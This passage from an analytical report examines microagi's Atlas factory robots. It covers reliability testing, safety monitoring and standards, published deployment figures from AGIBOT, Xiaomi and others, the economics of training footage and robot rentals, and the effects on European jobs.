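| 1 | 4,750 | 79 | 24 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 105 | 32 |
| 3 | 7,750 | 129 | 39 |

The two sides should agree in advance on how many failures the test allows. If they can extend the test after every failure, a robot with a success rate below 99.9% gets several chances to pass.

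The calculation also assumes that the test resembles normal production. If all 3,000 housings come from one batch, the result is weak evidence about the next batch. If the test uses 750 housings of each of the four versions, it supports 99.9% for that mixture but only 99.6% for any single version. The buyer should run the test across different shifts and lighting conditions, with fresh castings and the usual number of rejects.

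The count of clean cycles restarts after retraining, because a new version of the network may fail where the old one did not. CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) reports that AGIBOT's G2 robot needs no more than four hours of retraining when a line switches to another product. At about 20 seconds per cycle, 3,000 clean cycles would take almost 17 hours, so the test could last four times as long as the retraining. Engineers can save time by first running a fixed set of difficult cases, such as wedged housings, and rejecting the new version if it does worse on them than the old one.

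microagi could also run a shorter test in Munich before it moves the robot. For example, 300 clean cycles support a success rate of 99% and would take an hour and a half with the housings. A robot that fails that test isn't ready for the customer's line.

### Noticing when the robot gets worse

A robot's performance can deteriorate after the test even if nobody changes its software. The gripper pads may wear down, a supplier may change the surface of the castings, or somebody may bump the camera.

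At a 99.9% success rate, the robot should fail on an average of 1.5 housings a shift. Three or more failures would happen by chance in about one shift in five, so engineers needn't worry about them. Six or more would happen by chance in only about one shift in 220, so engineers should look for a cause before they add those failures to the next round of training.

The factory also needs a way to keep working when the robot breaks down. The simplest is to leave enough room at the workstation for a person to load the fixture by hand, which means someone on each shift still has to know how.

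### Stopping the robot before it does harm

According to redalpine, microagi adds safety software that monitors the robot and stops it in situations the model can't handle. Hard limits restrict how fast, how far and how forcefully the robot can move, and microagi simulates many hours of failures before installing a robot.

redalpine doesn't explain how the software recognizes an unfamiliar situation. One common method is to compare the network's internal summary of the camera image with its summaries of the training images, and to stop the robot if the nearest match is too far away. Another is to compute several movements from different random starting numbers and see whether they disagree. Disagreement can be a false alarm, though, because there may be two good ways to reach around an obstacle.

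False alarms limit how sensitive such a monitor can be. Suppose five of the 480 cycles in a shift are truly abnormal, and the monitor catches 80% of them but also stops the robot in 1% of normal cycles. It would stop the robot about nine times, and about five of those stops would be needless. Workers may then begin restarting the robot without checking. If the engineers make the monitor less sensitive, it will miss more real problems.

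Hard limits have the advantage that they work even if the software hasn't noticed anything unusual. The energy in a collision is

*E* = ½ *m* *v*²

where *m* is the moving mass and *v* its speed. An arm with 10 kg of moving mass carries 5 joules at one meter per second, but only 0.3 joules at a quarter of that speed. Slowing down makes a collision much less dangerous, at the price of a longer cycle. A limit on range can keep the arm out of an aisle, and a limit on force can stop it from bending a pin.

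Trials alone cannot show that a neural network is safe enough to protect people. Many safety functions on industrial robots must meet a reliability level called PL d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this in trials would take three million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 340 years with one robot. Engineers therefore usually put the safety limits in a separate controller that can override the model's output.

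### The rules for factory robots

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a thorough revision in early 2025, the first since 2011. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the gripper, the parts and the surroundings. The revision added cybersecurity requirements and brought in limits on how hard a robot may press or strike a person, which had previously been in a separate document. Part 2 matters most for Atlas because a robot that is safe on its own can become dangerous once it holds a sharp casting.

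One way to protect people without a fence is to stop the robot when they come too close. Safety calculations usually assume a person approaches at 1.6 meters per second. If the system needs half a second to detect someone and stop the arm, that person covers 80 cm in that time. The scanner has to react at a greater distance than that because the arm also moves while it brakes.

Humanoids that balance on two legs are harder to stop safely. An ordinary arm can lock its brakes when the power goes off, but a walking robot may fall over and hit someone. In 2025 an ISO working group was drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. Without a finished standard, a company that installs a walking robot has to work out its own protective measures and justify them in a risk assessment. It could fence off an area wider than the robot is tall, but then it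 loses much of the benefit of a robot that fits into spaces designed for people. Robots with a humanoid upper body on a stable wheeled base avoid most of the risk of falling.

In the EU, a new Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Three of its provisions could affect Atlas:

- The company that assembles the complete machine is its manufacturer. It has to assess the risks, declare that the machine complies and attach the CE mark. If microagi combines a Unitree robot with a gripper and a model, that duty probably falls on microagi.
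- An independent body has to assess safety functions that rely on machine learning with "self-evolving" behavior. The wording leaves room for dispute over a network that stops learning once it is installed.
- Anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties. The rule covers digital changes as well as physical ones, if they create a new hazard or increase a risk and call for new protective measures.

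These rules give microagi good reason to keep the protection of people separate from the model. If a conventional controller enforces the limits, microagi can retrain the model without changing the safety functions. A learned monitor might need an outside assessment if the factory relied on it to keep the robot away from people, but not if it only prevented damaged parts.

### Eight robots on a tablet line

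The best-documented factory deployment of 2026 is at the Chinese electronics manufacturer Longcheer. There, AGIBOT's G2, a wheeled robot with a humanoid torso and two arms, loads tablets into test equipment, removes them and sorts out the defective ones. The task is similar to the housing example, though tablets are flat, clean and identical.

The first G2 arrived at the plant in Nanchang for stress tests in December 2025, and by May eight were covering a whole section of quality inspection, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot's 15,000th Embodied Robot Officially Rolls Off Production Line* (2026). In the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), AGIBOT's senior vice president Yao Maoqing says the first workstation took about four months and later copies took one to two weeks. The shorter time supports redalpine's expectation that repeat installations get cheaper,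 at least when the workstations are nearly the same.

In April AGIBOT announced that the G2 had completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. By the 3/*n* rule, that supports a success rate of at least 99.87%. But CnTechPost reports that each operation takes 18 to 20 seconds, so one robot could complete at most 1,600 operations in eight hours. Either several robots shared the work, or an operation can count as more than one task.

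In a press release that month, AGIBOT (2026) reported more than 140 hours of cumulative operation with a "downtime loss" below 4%. That could mean up to 19 minutes of downtime in eight hours, about ten times what Formic claims. AGIBOT also promised operation with "minimal human intervention", while CnTechPost wrote that there was no human intervention. The head of the robotics division at Longcheer, the customer, said in the release that the project had met all its key targets, but Longcheer had taken part in the project and was not an independent judge.

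The longer test came in June, when AGIBOT broadcast the eight robots at work over six days. AGIBOT (2026) reported 64,828 tasks, a success rate of 99.99% and 17,625 finished units from the line. A success rate that rounds to 99.99% means that between four and nine tasks failed. With so few failures in that many tasks, the true failure rate under the same conditions was almost certainly below 0.03%.

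Reports differ on how many hours the robots worked. The Shanghai government's article describes operation around the clock, which would be 144 hours. AGIBOT gives "more than 64 hours", and The Robot Report's *AGIBOT produces 15,000th robot, marking a milestone in embodied AI deployment* (2026) gives about 100. Each robot completed a task every 28 seconds on average if it worked for 64 hours, or every 44 seconds if it worked for 100. Both are slower than the 19 to 20 seconds that AGIBOT had reported in April, perhaps because the robots had to wait for the test equipment.

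Outsiders could watch the robots on the broadcast, but Gasgoo's *AgiBot Deploys Robots on Smartphone Production Lines* (2026) points out that the public material doesn't show how long it takes to recover from a fault, how many engineers work behind the scenes or whether the robots always keep pace with the line. A factory would need to know all three to work out how many people the robots replace.

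### How recovery time changes the result

Gasgoo also reports results from a Joyson car-parts plant, where a G2 began work in late 2025. According to Junpu Intelligent, the system succeeded about 99% of the time and averaged 15.28 seconds per cycle, compared with 18 seconds on the original line.

Whether that is really faster depends on how long each failure stops the line. The effective time per part is

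*T* = *c* + *f* *r*

where *c* is the normal cycle time, *f* is the failure rate and *r* is the time it takes to recover. If a worker clears each failure in two minutes, *T* is 15.28 + 0.01 × 120, or about 16.5 seconds, and the robot is still ahead. If it takes five minutes, *T* is about 18.3 seconds and the original line was faster. The two are equal at about four and a half minutes.

### Xiaomi's progress in four months

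Xiaomi tested humanoids in its own car factory, where they picked self-tapping nuts from a feeder and put them into a fixture for tightening. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported in March that they had a 90.2% success rate over three hours of autonomous work, within the line's limit of 76 seconds per cycle. At 76 seconds per cycle, one workstation would complete about 142 cycles in three hours, and about 14 of them would fail.

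By July the success rate had risen to 98%, one percentage point below the rate for human workers, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). Failures had fallen to about a fifth of their earlier level in four months. The success rate reached 90% on each of two newer jobs, sorting side panels for center consoles and folding parts bins.

The robot's success rate was only one percentage point below people's, but it still failed about twice as often. A person who misplaces a nut will also usually notice and fix it. humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* notes that Xiaomi gave no cycle time, uptime, level of autonomy or number of parts for the new result. The robot could have reached 98% by working more slowly.

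The table converts the reported rates into failures per eight hours of work. It assumes that Xiaomi's robot kept to the 76-second cycle in July and that AGIBOT's eight robots shared the work equally over 64 hours.

| Robot and job | Reported success rate | Tasks in eight hours | Failures in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi, loading nuts, March 2026 | 90.2% | 379 | 37 |
| Xiaomi, loading nuts, July 2026 | 98% | 379 | 8 |
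| AGIBOT at Joyson | About 99% | 1,885 | 19 |
| AGIBOT at Longcheer, June 2026 | 99.99% | 1,013 per robot | 0.1 per robot |

At Joyson, the robot had a higher success rate than Xiaomi's but would fail more times per shift because it worked about five times as fast.

### Figure, UBTech, Agility and Amazon

The Californian startup Figure supplied the humanoids for BMW's pilot in Spartanburg. In November 2025 Figure reported that its robots had run for more than 1,250 hours, loaded over 90,000 sheet-metal parts into a welding fixture and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. A cycle of three parts took 84 seconds, so 1,250 hours would be enough for about 160,000 parts. The robots therefore probably spent much of the time waiting. Figure's performance criteria included a success rate above 99% and zero interventions per shift, but the company did not publish how often people had intervened.

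An executive at UBTech, one of microagi's suppliers, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the company's Walker S2 humanoids were 30% to 50% as productive as human workers, and only in tasks such as stacking boxes and quality control. At 40%, a factory would need five robots to do the work of two people on one shift, though the robots could also work at night.

Agility Robotics has one of the longest commercial records. By November 2025 its Digit humanoids had moved more than 100,000 plastic bins at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO. That is about 270 per working day since the commercial contract began in June 2024, which isn't many for a warehouse. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reports that Digit is due to start work at a Kansas factory of the farm equipment maker AGCO in 2027.

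In October 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, an Amazon system that coordinated several robot arms in a warehouse. A February 2026 update to the article says that Amazon no longer uses Blue Jay in operations but is keeping the underlying technology. Amazon can afford to abandon a system after four months, but a smaller manufacturer that had rebuilt a line around one would have more trouble, which is an argument for renting robots.

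Almost all these figures come from the companies that built or used the robots. The figures may be accurate, but companies choose which weeks and workstations to publish results from. A buyer could ask for the complete log of a comparable installation, including the weeks before an announcement, and for the name of whoever counted the failures.

### How many robots are at work

The count of eight robots at Longcheer is consistent with microagi's July estimate that there were robots in the low hundreds worldwide, with about a dozen in the largest deployment. redalpine put the number of serious ones in Europe at no more than a handful.

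The numbers grew in the following months, though much of the growth was still only planned. In April AGIBOT had aimed to put 100 robots on production lines by the third quarter. In November it agreed with Lens Technology to install dozens of G2s on smartphone testing lines, but Gasgoo notes that Lens has not released long-term operating data. In early December HumanoidMegaHub reported that Amazon was running a 62-billion-parameter robot model on 500 robots. If they all do regular work, Amazon alone has more working robots than microagi's July estimate for the whole world, and the largest deployment is about 40 times the size of the one redalpine described.

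Production and shipment figures are a poor guide to how many robots are working. AGIBOT had built 15,000 robots by the end of June, but its best-known factory deployment had eight at the time. Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the third quarter, HumanoidMegaHub reports, and most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and other public venues, where a robot that greets visitors doesn't need a 99.9% success rate.

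### microagi's own deployments

When SiliconANGLE reported on Atlas in July 2026, only one of Atlas's five customers was preparing to install robots. Manufacturers had let microagi record their work, but the company had not yet shown that its robots could do that work for a full shift.

A useful first report from that customer would give the number of cycles, every intervention, the recovery times and the line's speed before and after the robot arrived. At one cycle per minute, a single workstation running one shift a day would complete 9,600 cycles in a month of 20 working days. That would support a 99.9% success rate if the robot failed no more than four times.

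## The business case, and what it means for workers

microagi has two sources of income. Laboratories pay for licenses to use Shift's footage, and factories pay rent for robots that microagi buys and sets up. Footage brings in money as soon as a laboratory accepts a delivery. Renting out robots ties up cash in hardware for years, and since microagi had no robots on a customer's line in July 2026, most of its revenue until then probably came from footage.

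A non-exclusive license lets microagi sell the same hour of video several times. If four laboratories each pay $30, the hour earns $120. A laboratory that wants exclusive use of the hour, as some in Semafor's report did, should therefore have to pay about $120. microagi might accept less, because it can't be sure of making all four sales.

### What an hour of footage sells for

microagi has not published its prices, but Chinese suppliers' prices give an idea of the market. 易 (2026), in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*, a report on the news site Huxiu, found in November that data recorded without a robot, such as head-camera video, sold for 100 to 300 yuan an hour. That is about $15 to $45. Teleoperated data cost 500 to 1,000 yuan, or about $75 to $150.

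A seamstress in the same report gets an extra 10 yuan an hour for wearing a camera at work. The difference between this bonus and the selling price isn't all profit, because the supplier may pay for hours it cannot sell. If workers record 100 hours, the supplier approves 70, and the laboratory accepts 80% of those, the supplier earns money from only 56 hours.

Processing can cost more than filming. According to EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026), an unnamed industry expert told the newsletter ChinaTalk that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to record and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare for training. The prices on Huxiu are far lower, so that footage probably comes with little processing. Custom orders are also risky at these costs. If a laboratory orders 10,000 hours of people loading one type of dishwasher and then rejects half, few other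 buyers will want the rejected footage.

Some suppliers may be losing money. insidecm's *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* estimates from AGIBOT's disclosures that labor alone costs between 265 and 2,244 yuan per hour of robot data, and suggests that Chinese data factories may be selling below cost. In July 2026 the founder of one egocentric-data company told the technology site Leiphone that at most five such companies, including his own, were making money.

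Demand is growing quickly, though. *피지컬 AI 학습비 낮출 '1인칭 영상' 가공 경쟁 본격화* (조, 2026), a report in South Korea's Electronic Times, describes an American robot-data company that wants the video AI firm Twelve Labs to analyze at least 7.3 million hours of video a year. NVIDIA used more than 400,000 hours of first-person video to train GR00T 2, the robot model it released in November. In a test of 72 tasks, adding all of that video raised the robot's average progress from 50% to 70%, according to 易. At the Chinese prices, 400,000 hours would cost $6 million to $18 million, which a large laboratory can easily afford for a gain of that size.

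The brokerage Zheshang Securities forecasts that the market for egocentric data will reach 102.8 billion yuan, about $15 billion, in 2030. At 100 yuan an hour, that would buy about a billion hours of data, more than the 876 million hours in Goldberg's 100,000-year gap. The forecast assumes that demand rises steeply while prices fall, and 易 notes that nobody has authoritative figures for current sales.

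### What $55 million would buy

If microagi spent the whole round on recorders at $6 an hour, it would get about 9.2 million hours of video:

$55,000,000 / $6 ≈ 9,170,000 hours

That would supply Twelve Labs' customer for about 15 months but leave microagi no money for cameras, storage, computing, staff or robots. If microagi paid for all the footage but accepted only half, it would have about 4.6 million usable hours. At Shift's American rate of $20 an hour, the $55 million would buy 2.75 million hours before any rejections.

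The round would pay for far fewer hours once processing is included. By the ChinaTalk expert's figures, recording and preparing an hour of footage costs 600 to 800 yuan, or about $90 to $120. At that rate, the round would pay for roughly 460,000 to 610,000 hours, not much more than NVIDIA used for a single model. microagi therefore has to resell its footage repeatedly, process it far more cheaply, or both.

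### What robots cost to buy and to rent

Semafor and redalpine describe microagi's robot rentals but give no price. The American humanoid maker Agility has published more detail because it had to file its accounts before going public in November. The prices for its next robot, Digit v5, come from *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026). The Chinese price is insidecm's average for 577 Kuavo humanoids sold by their manufacturer, Leju.

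| Item | Price | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kuavo humanoid, bought | 308,100 yuan (about $46,000) | 2025 |
| Digit v5, bought | About $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance | September 2026 |
| Digit v5, rented | About $8,500 a month, plus $25,000 for deployment | September 2026 |

Chinese robots are much cheaper than Western ones, but the Berlin research institute MERICS thinks they are still far too expensive for widespread use. It estimates that their costs would have to fall by at least half.

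Agility's rental price is still largely a plan. Sankar (2026) calculates in *Agility Robotics*, a venture capital firm's analysis, that Agility earned $213,349 in 2025 from the revenue category that includes rentals. At $8,500 a month, that would pay for at most 25 months of work by one robot.

Published estimates of a robot's hourly cost range from $2 to more than $35. Minevich (2026) explains in *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* that they count different things. The $2 estimate, from the consultancy Roland Berger, covers electricity, software and maintenance but not the robot itself. The number of hours the robot works affects the hourly cost even more. Agility expects a Digit v5 to cost about $400,000 over five years, which is $40 an hour if it works 2,000 hours a year and $20 if it works 4,000.

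### When a rented robot saves money

A factory should compare the rent with the wages it would pay for the same output. The monthly saving is

*w* *H* *a* *s* − (*R* + *D* + *w* *k*)

where *w* is the full cost of an hour of a worker's time, *H* is the number of hours the factory plans to run the robot, *a* is its uptime and *s* is its speed compared with a person's. *R* is the monthly rent, *D* is the monthly share of the deployment fee, and *k* is the number of hours that workers spend helping the robot.

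The example uses Agility's rental price and spreads the deployment fee over a three-year contract, which makes *R* + *D* about $9,200 a month. The robot is available 95% of the time and works at 70% of a person's speed. In each eight-hour shift, a worker spends 20 minutes on four interventions and 30 minutes on checks and setup. The factory runs 20 days a month. Agility uses $30 an hour as the full cost of an American worker, and the table also includes a rate of $50 an hour for a factory with higher wages.

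| Shifts per day | Output at $30 an hour | Robot's cost | Output at $50 an hour | Robot's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,200 | $9,700 | $5,300 | $10,000 |
| 2 | $6,400 | $10,200 | $10,600 | $10,900 |
| 3 | $9,600 | $10,700 | $16,000 | $11,700 |

At $30 an hour, the factory loses money on every schedule. With two shifts, the robot would have to work about 12% faster than a person to break even. At $50 an hour, two shifts nearly break even and three shifts save about $4,300 a month. But if the robot were only 40% as productive as a person, which is within the range UBTech's executive gave for the Walker S2, it would produce $9,600 worth of work a month on three shifts and still lose money.

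Sankar puts the break-even point for Digit at about 330 hours a month, or two shifts. This estimate compares the robot's hourly cost with a warehouse worker's, without adjusting for speed. At 70% of a worker's speed and 95% uptime, the robot would need to run almost 500 hours a month to break even.

The factory also has to be able to use the worker's time that a robot frees up. One robot in this example does about two thirds of a worker's job, so somebody still has to do the remaining third. Three robots could replace two workers on the same shift, if the work can be divided that way. If nobody will take the job, the factory would instead compare the rent with the value of the production it loses, which may be much higher than a wage.

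### What microagi could charge

microagi could ask for less than Agility does if it used cheaper robots. In the example with two shifts at $30 an hour, the factory would break even at a rent of about $5,400 a month with no deployment fee. Over three years, microagi would receive $194,000. A robot at the Kuavo's price would leave $148,000 for engineers, repairs and computing. With only one shift, the same calculation leaves about $51,000.

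If two engineers, each costing $12,000 a month, took four months to set up the first workstation, as long as AGIBOT took at Longcheer, their work would cost $96,000. The first robot would lose money on one shift and make some money on two. If a copy took them two weeks, their work on it would cost only about $12,000. microagi should therefore prefer customers with many similar workstations, even if the first such customer is harder to win.

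Buying the robots is the larger problem. At $46,000 per robot, the entire $55 million would buy about 1,200. Kilic's target of 20 million robots would cost $920 billion, or $460 billion if the price halved. Sankar assumes lenders would advance 80% of a robot's cost, which would still leave microagi to find $184 billion at the current price.

microagi's promise to charge rent only if the robot works protects the customer but makes borrowing harder. Sankar explains that a lender prefers payments that the customer owes whatever happens, while payment for a service depends on the supplier continuing to perform. If a robot fails, microagi would lose the rent and still owe the loan.

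Formic already runs a robot rental business in the United States. According to Dina, customers pay a single monthly fee and nothing upfront, and Formic claims that 97% of them renew. It runs hundreds of robots at more than 100 sites and is working with Physical Intelligence to adapt that company's models to factories. If the work succeeds, Formic could offer its existing customers something close to Atlas.

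### How the round compares with others in 2026

Fifty-five million dollars is a lot for a company less than a year old, but small beside what robot makers raised in 2026.

| Company | Business | Money raised | Month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neura Robotics | Robots, Germany | Up to $1.4 billion | June |
| microagi | Footage and factory robots, Germany | $55 million | July |
| Humanoid | Humanoids, Britain | $152 million | July |
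| Unitree | Robots, China | About $905 million | August |
| Formic | Robot rental, United States | $50 million, partly debt | October |
| Enact | Robots, Europe | $30 million | October |
| Agility | Humanoids, United States | About $465 million | November |
| Humyn Labs | Training data, mainly India, Brazil and South Korea | $47 million, including $21 million of debt | November |

Unitree and Agility raised their money by going public. Agility began trading on November 5, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). More listings may follow, since Caixin's *China's Embodied AI Boom Faces Public Market Test* (2026) counted some 370 Chinese startups in the field and about 50 seeking to go public by July.

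Several European companies want the same customers as Atlas. SiliconANGLE's *Humanoid raises $152M at $1.35B valuation to bring human-like robots into factories* (2026) reports that London-based Humanoid has a binding agreement to supply the German manufacturer Schaeffler with 1,000 to 2,000 robots by 2032. Bosch has invested in Humanoid and will build its robots. Enact is targeting Europe's mid-sized manufacturers with robots that measure force in their motors, according to Ciupek's *Roboter soll fühlen, was seine Motoren spüren* (2026). RobCo, based in microagi's home city, reached a valuation of at least $1 billion in October, six years after its founding, according to TUM's *RobCo* (2026).

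Humyn Labs competes with Shift more directly. *Humyn Labs raises $47M to bridge the gap* (Dotson, 2026) reports that the company has recorded up to 200,000 hours of household tasks with head-mounted cameras. But it also sells speech recordings and face images, so robotics is only part of its business.

### Whether the data is a lasting advantage

redalpine bases its case for a lasting advantage on microagi's recordings. "No one can buy Alexandria," it writes. But microagi sells Shift's footage to laboratories. If Alexandria includes that footage, competitors can already license part of it, or at least use models trained on it.

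Robot data is scarce, which supports the argument. Recordings from a customer's production line are especially scarce because a competitor can't collect them without access to the factory.

But ordinary footage is becoming less scarce. Build AI has published 100,000 hours of factory video, and Le Fil Robotique's *RoboCap-10k* (2026) describes a newer collection with 10,000 hours of unscripted work and precise distance measurements. In August, von Csefalvay (2026) wrote in *The view from Skeleton Coast* of an "ocean" of egocentric data in a market where everybody sells the same commodity. He was about to release his own data product, so he had a reason to call his competitors' footage ordinary.

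Newcomers can also catch up quickly. Memories.ai, a San Francisco startup that has raised only $16 million, says its network recorded more than a million hours of footage in its first month of testing (Shao, 2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*). It aims for ten million by March 2027 and lists three of the five leading AI laboratories as customers. A manager at a Chinese data company told 易 that the business is easy to enter and offers little protection from competitors.

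Even a large lead in hours of footage may not help much. In Dyna's experiments, each doubling of human video added about three percentage points to the robot's score. If that held for microagi, a competitor with half as much footage of the same quality would be only about three points behind.

Laboratories are also collecting their own footage. The humanoid maker Figure began paying people to film chores in August, and by October they had uploaded 37.5 million clips from 112 countries. The Chinese retailer JD.com plans to collect ten million hours in two years with the help of up to 600,000 people. 易 expects common household footage to get cheaper, and footage of complex work, rare settings or touch to remain more expensive. microagi's sensor gloves could help it supply the more expensive kind.

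Laboratories might also lose interest in the footage. The roboticist Alan Fern told Rest of World that it is "very unproven" that egocentric video and teleoperation will lead to robots that can work anywhere. GR00T 2 is good evidence that video helps, but laboratories will buy fewer hours of it if they find a cheaper way to get the same improvement.

The customer's own recordings are the most likely to make a factory robot reliable, and microagi has promised to leave them with the customer. A manufacturer could take them to another supplier when its contract ends. microagi would keep what its engineers had learned, such as which gripper suits an oily casting or how many demonstrations a similar job needed. That experience is hard to buy and could become an advantage once microagi has completed several installations, while its stock of household video looks much easier for competitors to match.

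### The case for Europe

microagi tells European manufacturers that they are falling behind China. According to Chowdhry, it cites 295,000 factory robots installed in China in 2024 and about 85,000 in Europe. Both figures agree with the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025) counted 542,076 installations worldwide in 2024 and put Europe's share at 16%, or roughly 87,000.

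China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, 20% more than the year before and 59% of the world's total, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Popa's *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (2026) reports that EU installations fell by 11%. IFR's *Germany Installed 41 Percent of the EU's Industrial Robots* (2026) gives 24,842 for Germany, which implies about 60,600 for the EU. China therefore installed almost six robots for every one in the EU, up from a little over four in 2024.

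Europe looks less backward by other measures. microagi says Europe produces about 15% of the world's manufactured goods, so its 16% share of new robots in 2024 was in proportion to its output. IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) ranks Germany third for robots per worker, with 469 for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, about three times the world average of 152. In figures the IFR published earlier in 2026, Germany had 449 and China 166. China is buying robots much faster, but German factories still had far more per employee.

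Nearly all of these are conventional robots that run written programs. microagi argues that China's lead will compound because larger fleets produce more data to learn from. That argument applies to robots that run learned models, which are still rare. A welding robot that repeats the same path produces very little data that could teach another robot to handle loose parts. Kilic gives Europe 12 to 18 months to build an edge in robotics, but the IFR's figures don't support any particular deadline.

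The aging workforce is a stronger argument. The EU's median age rose from 39.6 to 44.9 in two decades, and the European Commission estimates that the bloc could lose 18.8 million workers by 2050, according to The Next Web. microagi points to nearly 40 million EU workers over 55. Those who retire will take with them skills that nobody has written down. Recording these workers on the job could preserve some of those skills, whether or not a robot uses the footage.

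### Would the robots take jobs?

Kilic uses the same figures to answer the question about jobs. He told The Next Web that the replacements for Europe's retiring workers "were never born". *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, similarly told investors that older workers are retiring and young people don't want such jobs.

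Kilic's target of 20 million robots goes well beyond the shortage. A loss of 18.8 million workers by 2050 is about 750,000 a year, or fewer than four million in five years. JPMorgan estimates that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one worker, so at that rate 20 million robots would do the work of ten million people. Not all of the robots would be in the EU, and many retirements will come sooner than an even spread suggests. But if Kilic reached his target, some of the robots would probably do work that people would have been available to do.

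Kilic's second argument is that higher productivity leads to more production. He told Tech.eu that successful Chinese manufacturers often open new factories instead of replacing workers, and that lower costs bring prices down. Research on earlier robots gives this some support. *Robots and Firms* (2021), by Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots raised output by 20% to 25% within four years and employment by about 10%. But firms that did not adopt robots lost many jobs, so the growth at some factories came partly at the expense of workers at others.

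Studies of whole regions capture such losses better. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compared American regions between 1990 and 2007 and found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%.

The German evidence is more reassuring. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues found that robots had no effect on total employment between 1994 and 2014, because new jobs in services made up for those lost in manufacturing. Existing factory workers mostly stayed with their employer, often in a different job. The loss fell on young people, who had fewer manufacturing jobs open to them. Workers also received a smaller share of total income in the regions most exposed to robots.

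The German study is probably the best guide for Atlas's customers, but it covers robots that spread slowly and did narrow, repetitive jobs. A model that can learn a new task from a few hundred demonstrations could spread to more kinds of work faster, leaving people less time to move to other jobs. Still, the failure rates and rental costs of current robots suggest the change will not be sudden.

In the meantime, the filming provides work. Rest of World describes Gao Bo, a mother in her fifties in China, who films herself doing chores for six hours a day at 20 yuan an hour while she looks after her family. Such jobs may not last, because laboratories will want less footage of folding once robots can fold, and prices are likely to fall before then.

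### Sharing the gains

Critics such as EPIC's Calli Schroeder object that people get very little for footage that could help to replace workers. The seamstress described on Huxiu is a clearer example than a New Yorker who gets a free cleaning. She earns about $1.50 an hour for recordings that may sell for ten times as much or more, and many of her colleagues don't know where the videos go. Sewing depends so much on touch that a robot is unlikely to take over her work soon, and if one eventually does, it will be long after the payments have stopped.

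None of the offers that Shift, micro1 and Mindrift have published for people who record footage includes a share of later sales. By contrast, Agility is giving the customer that ordered 1,000 of its Digit robots the right to acquire Agility shares in proportion to the number of robots deployed, according to Sankar.

A royalty on footage would be fairly simple to calculate. If three laboratories each paid $30 for an hour of video, a 10% royalty would give the person who filmed it $9, more than the $6 micro1 advertised for an hour of filming. Shutterstock, a stock photography agency, already has a fund that pays contributors when the agency licenses their pictures for training AI. A royalty would pay nothing for footage that never sells, so it would work better on top of hourly pay than in place of it.

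Sharing the income from robots would bring each recorder much less. A fleet of 1,000 robots rented at $8,500 a month each would earn $102 million a year. One percent of that, divided among Shift's 20,000 recorders, would be $51 each a year. It would also be hard to decide how much each recorder deserves, because nobody can say how much footage of one person washing dishes contributed to a robot that packs boxes.

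The connection is much clearer in a factory, where the robot learns from a few identifiable people. Many German companies already pay employees part of the money their suggestions save, and works councils have a say in the rules for these schemes. In the earlier example with three shifts at $50 an hour, the robot saves the factory about $51,600 a year. If 20% went to the six workers whose recordings trained it, each would receive about $1,700 that year. A worker who expected to lose their job to the robot would probably prefer a guarantee of other work at the same pay.
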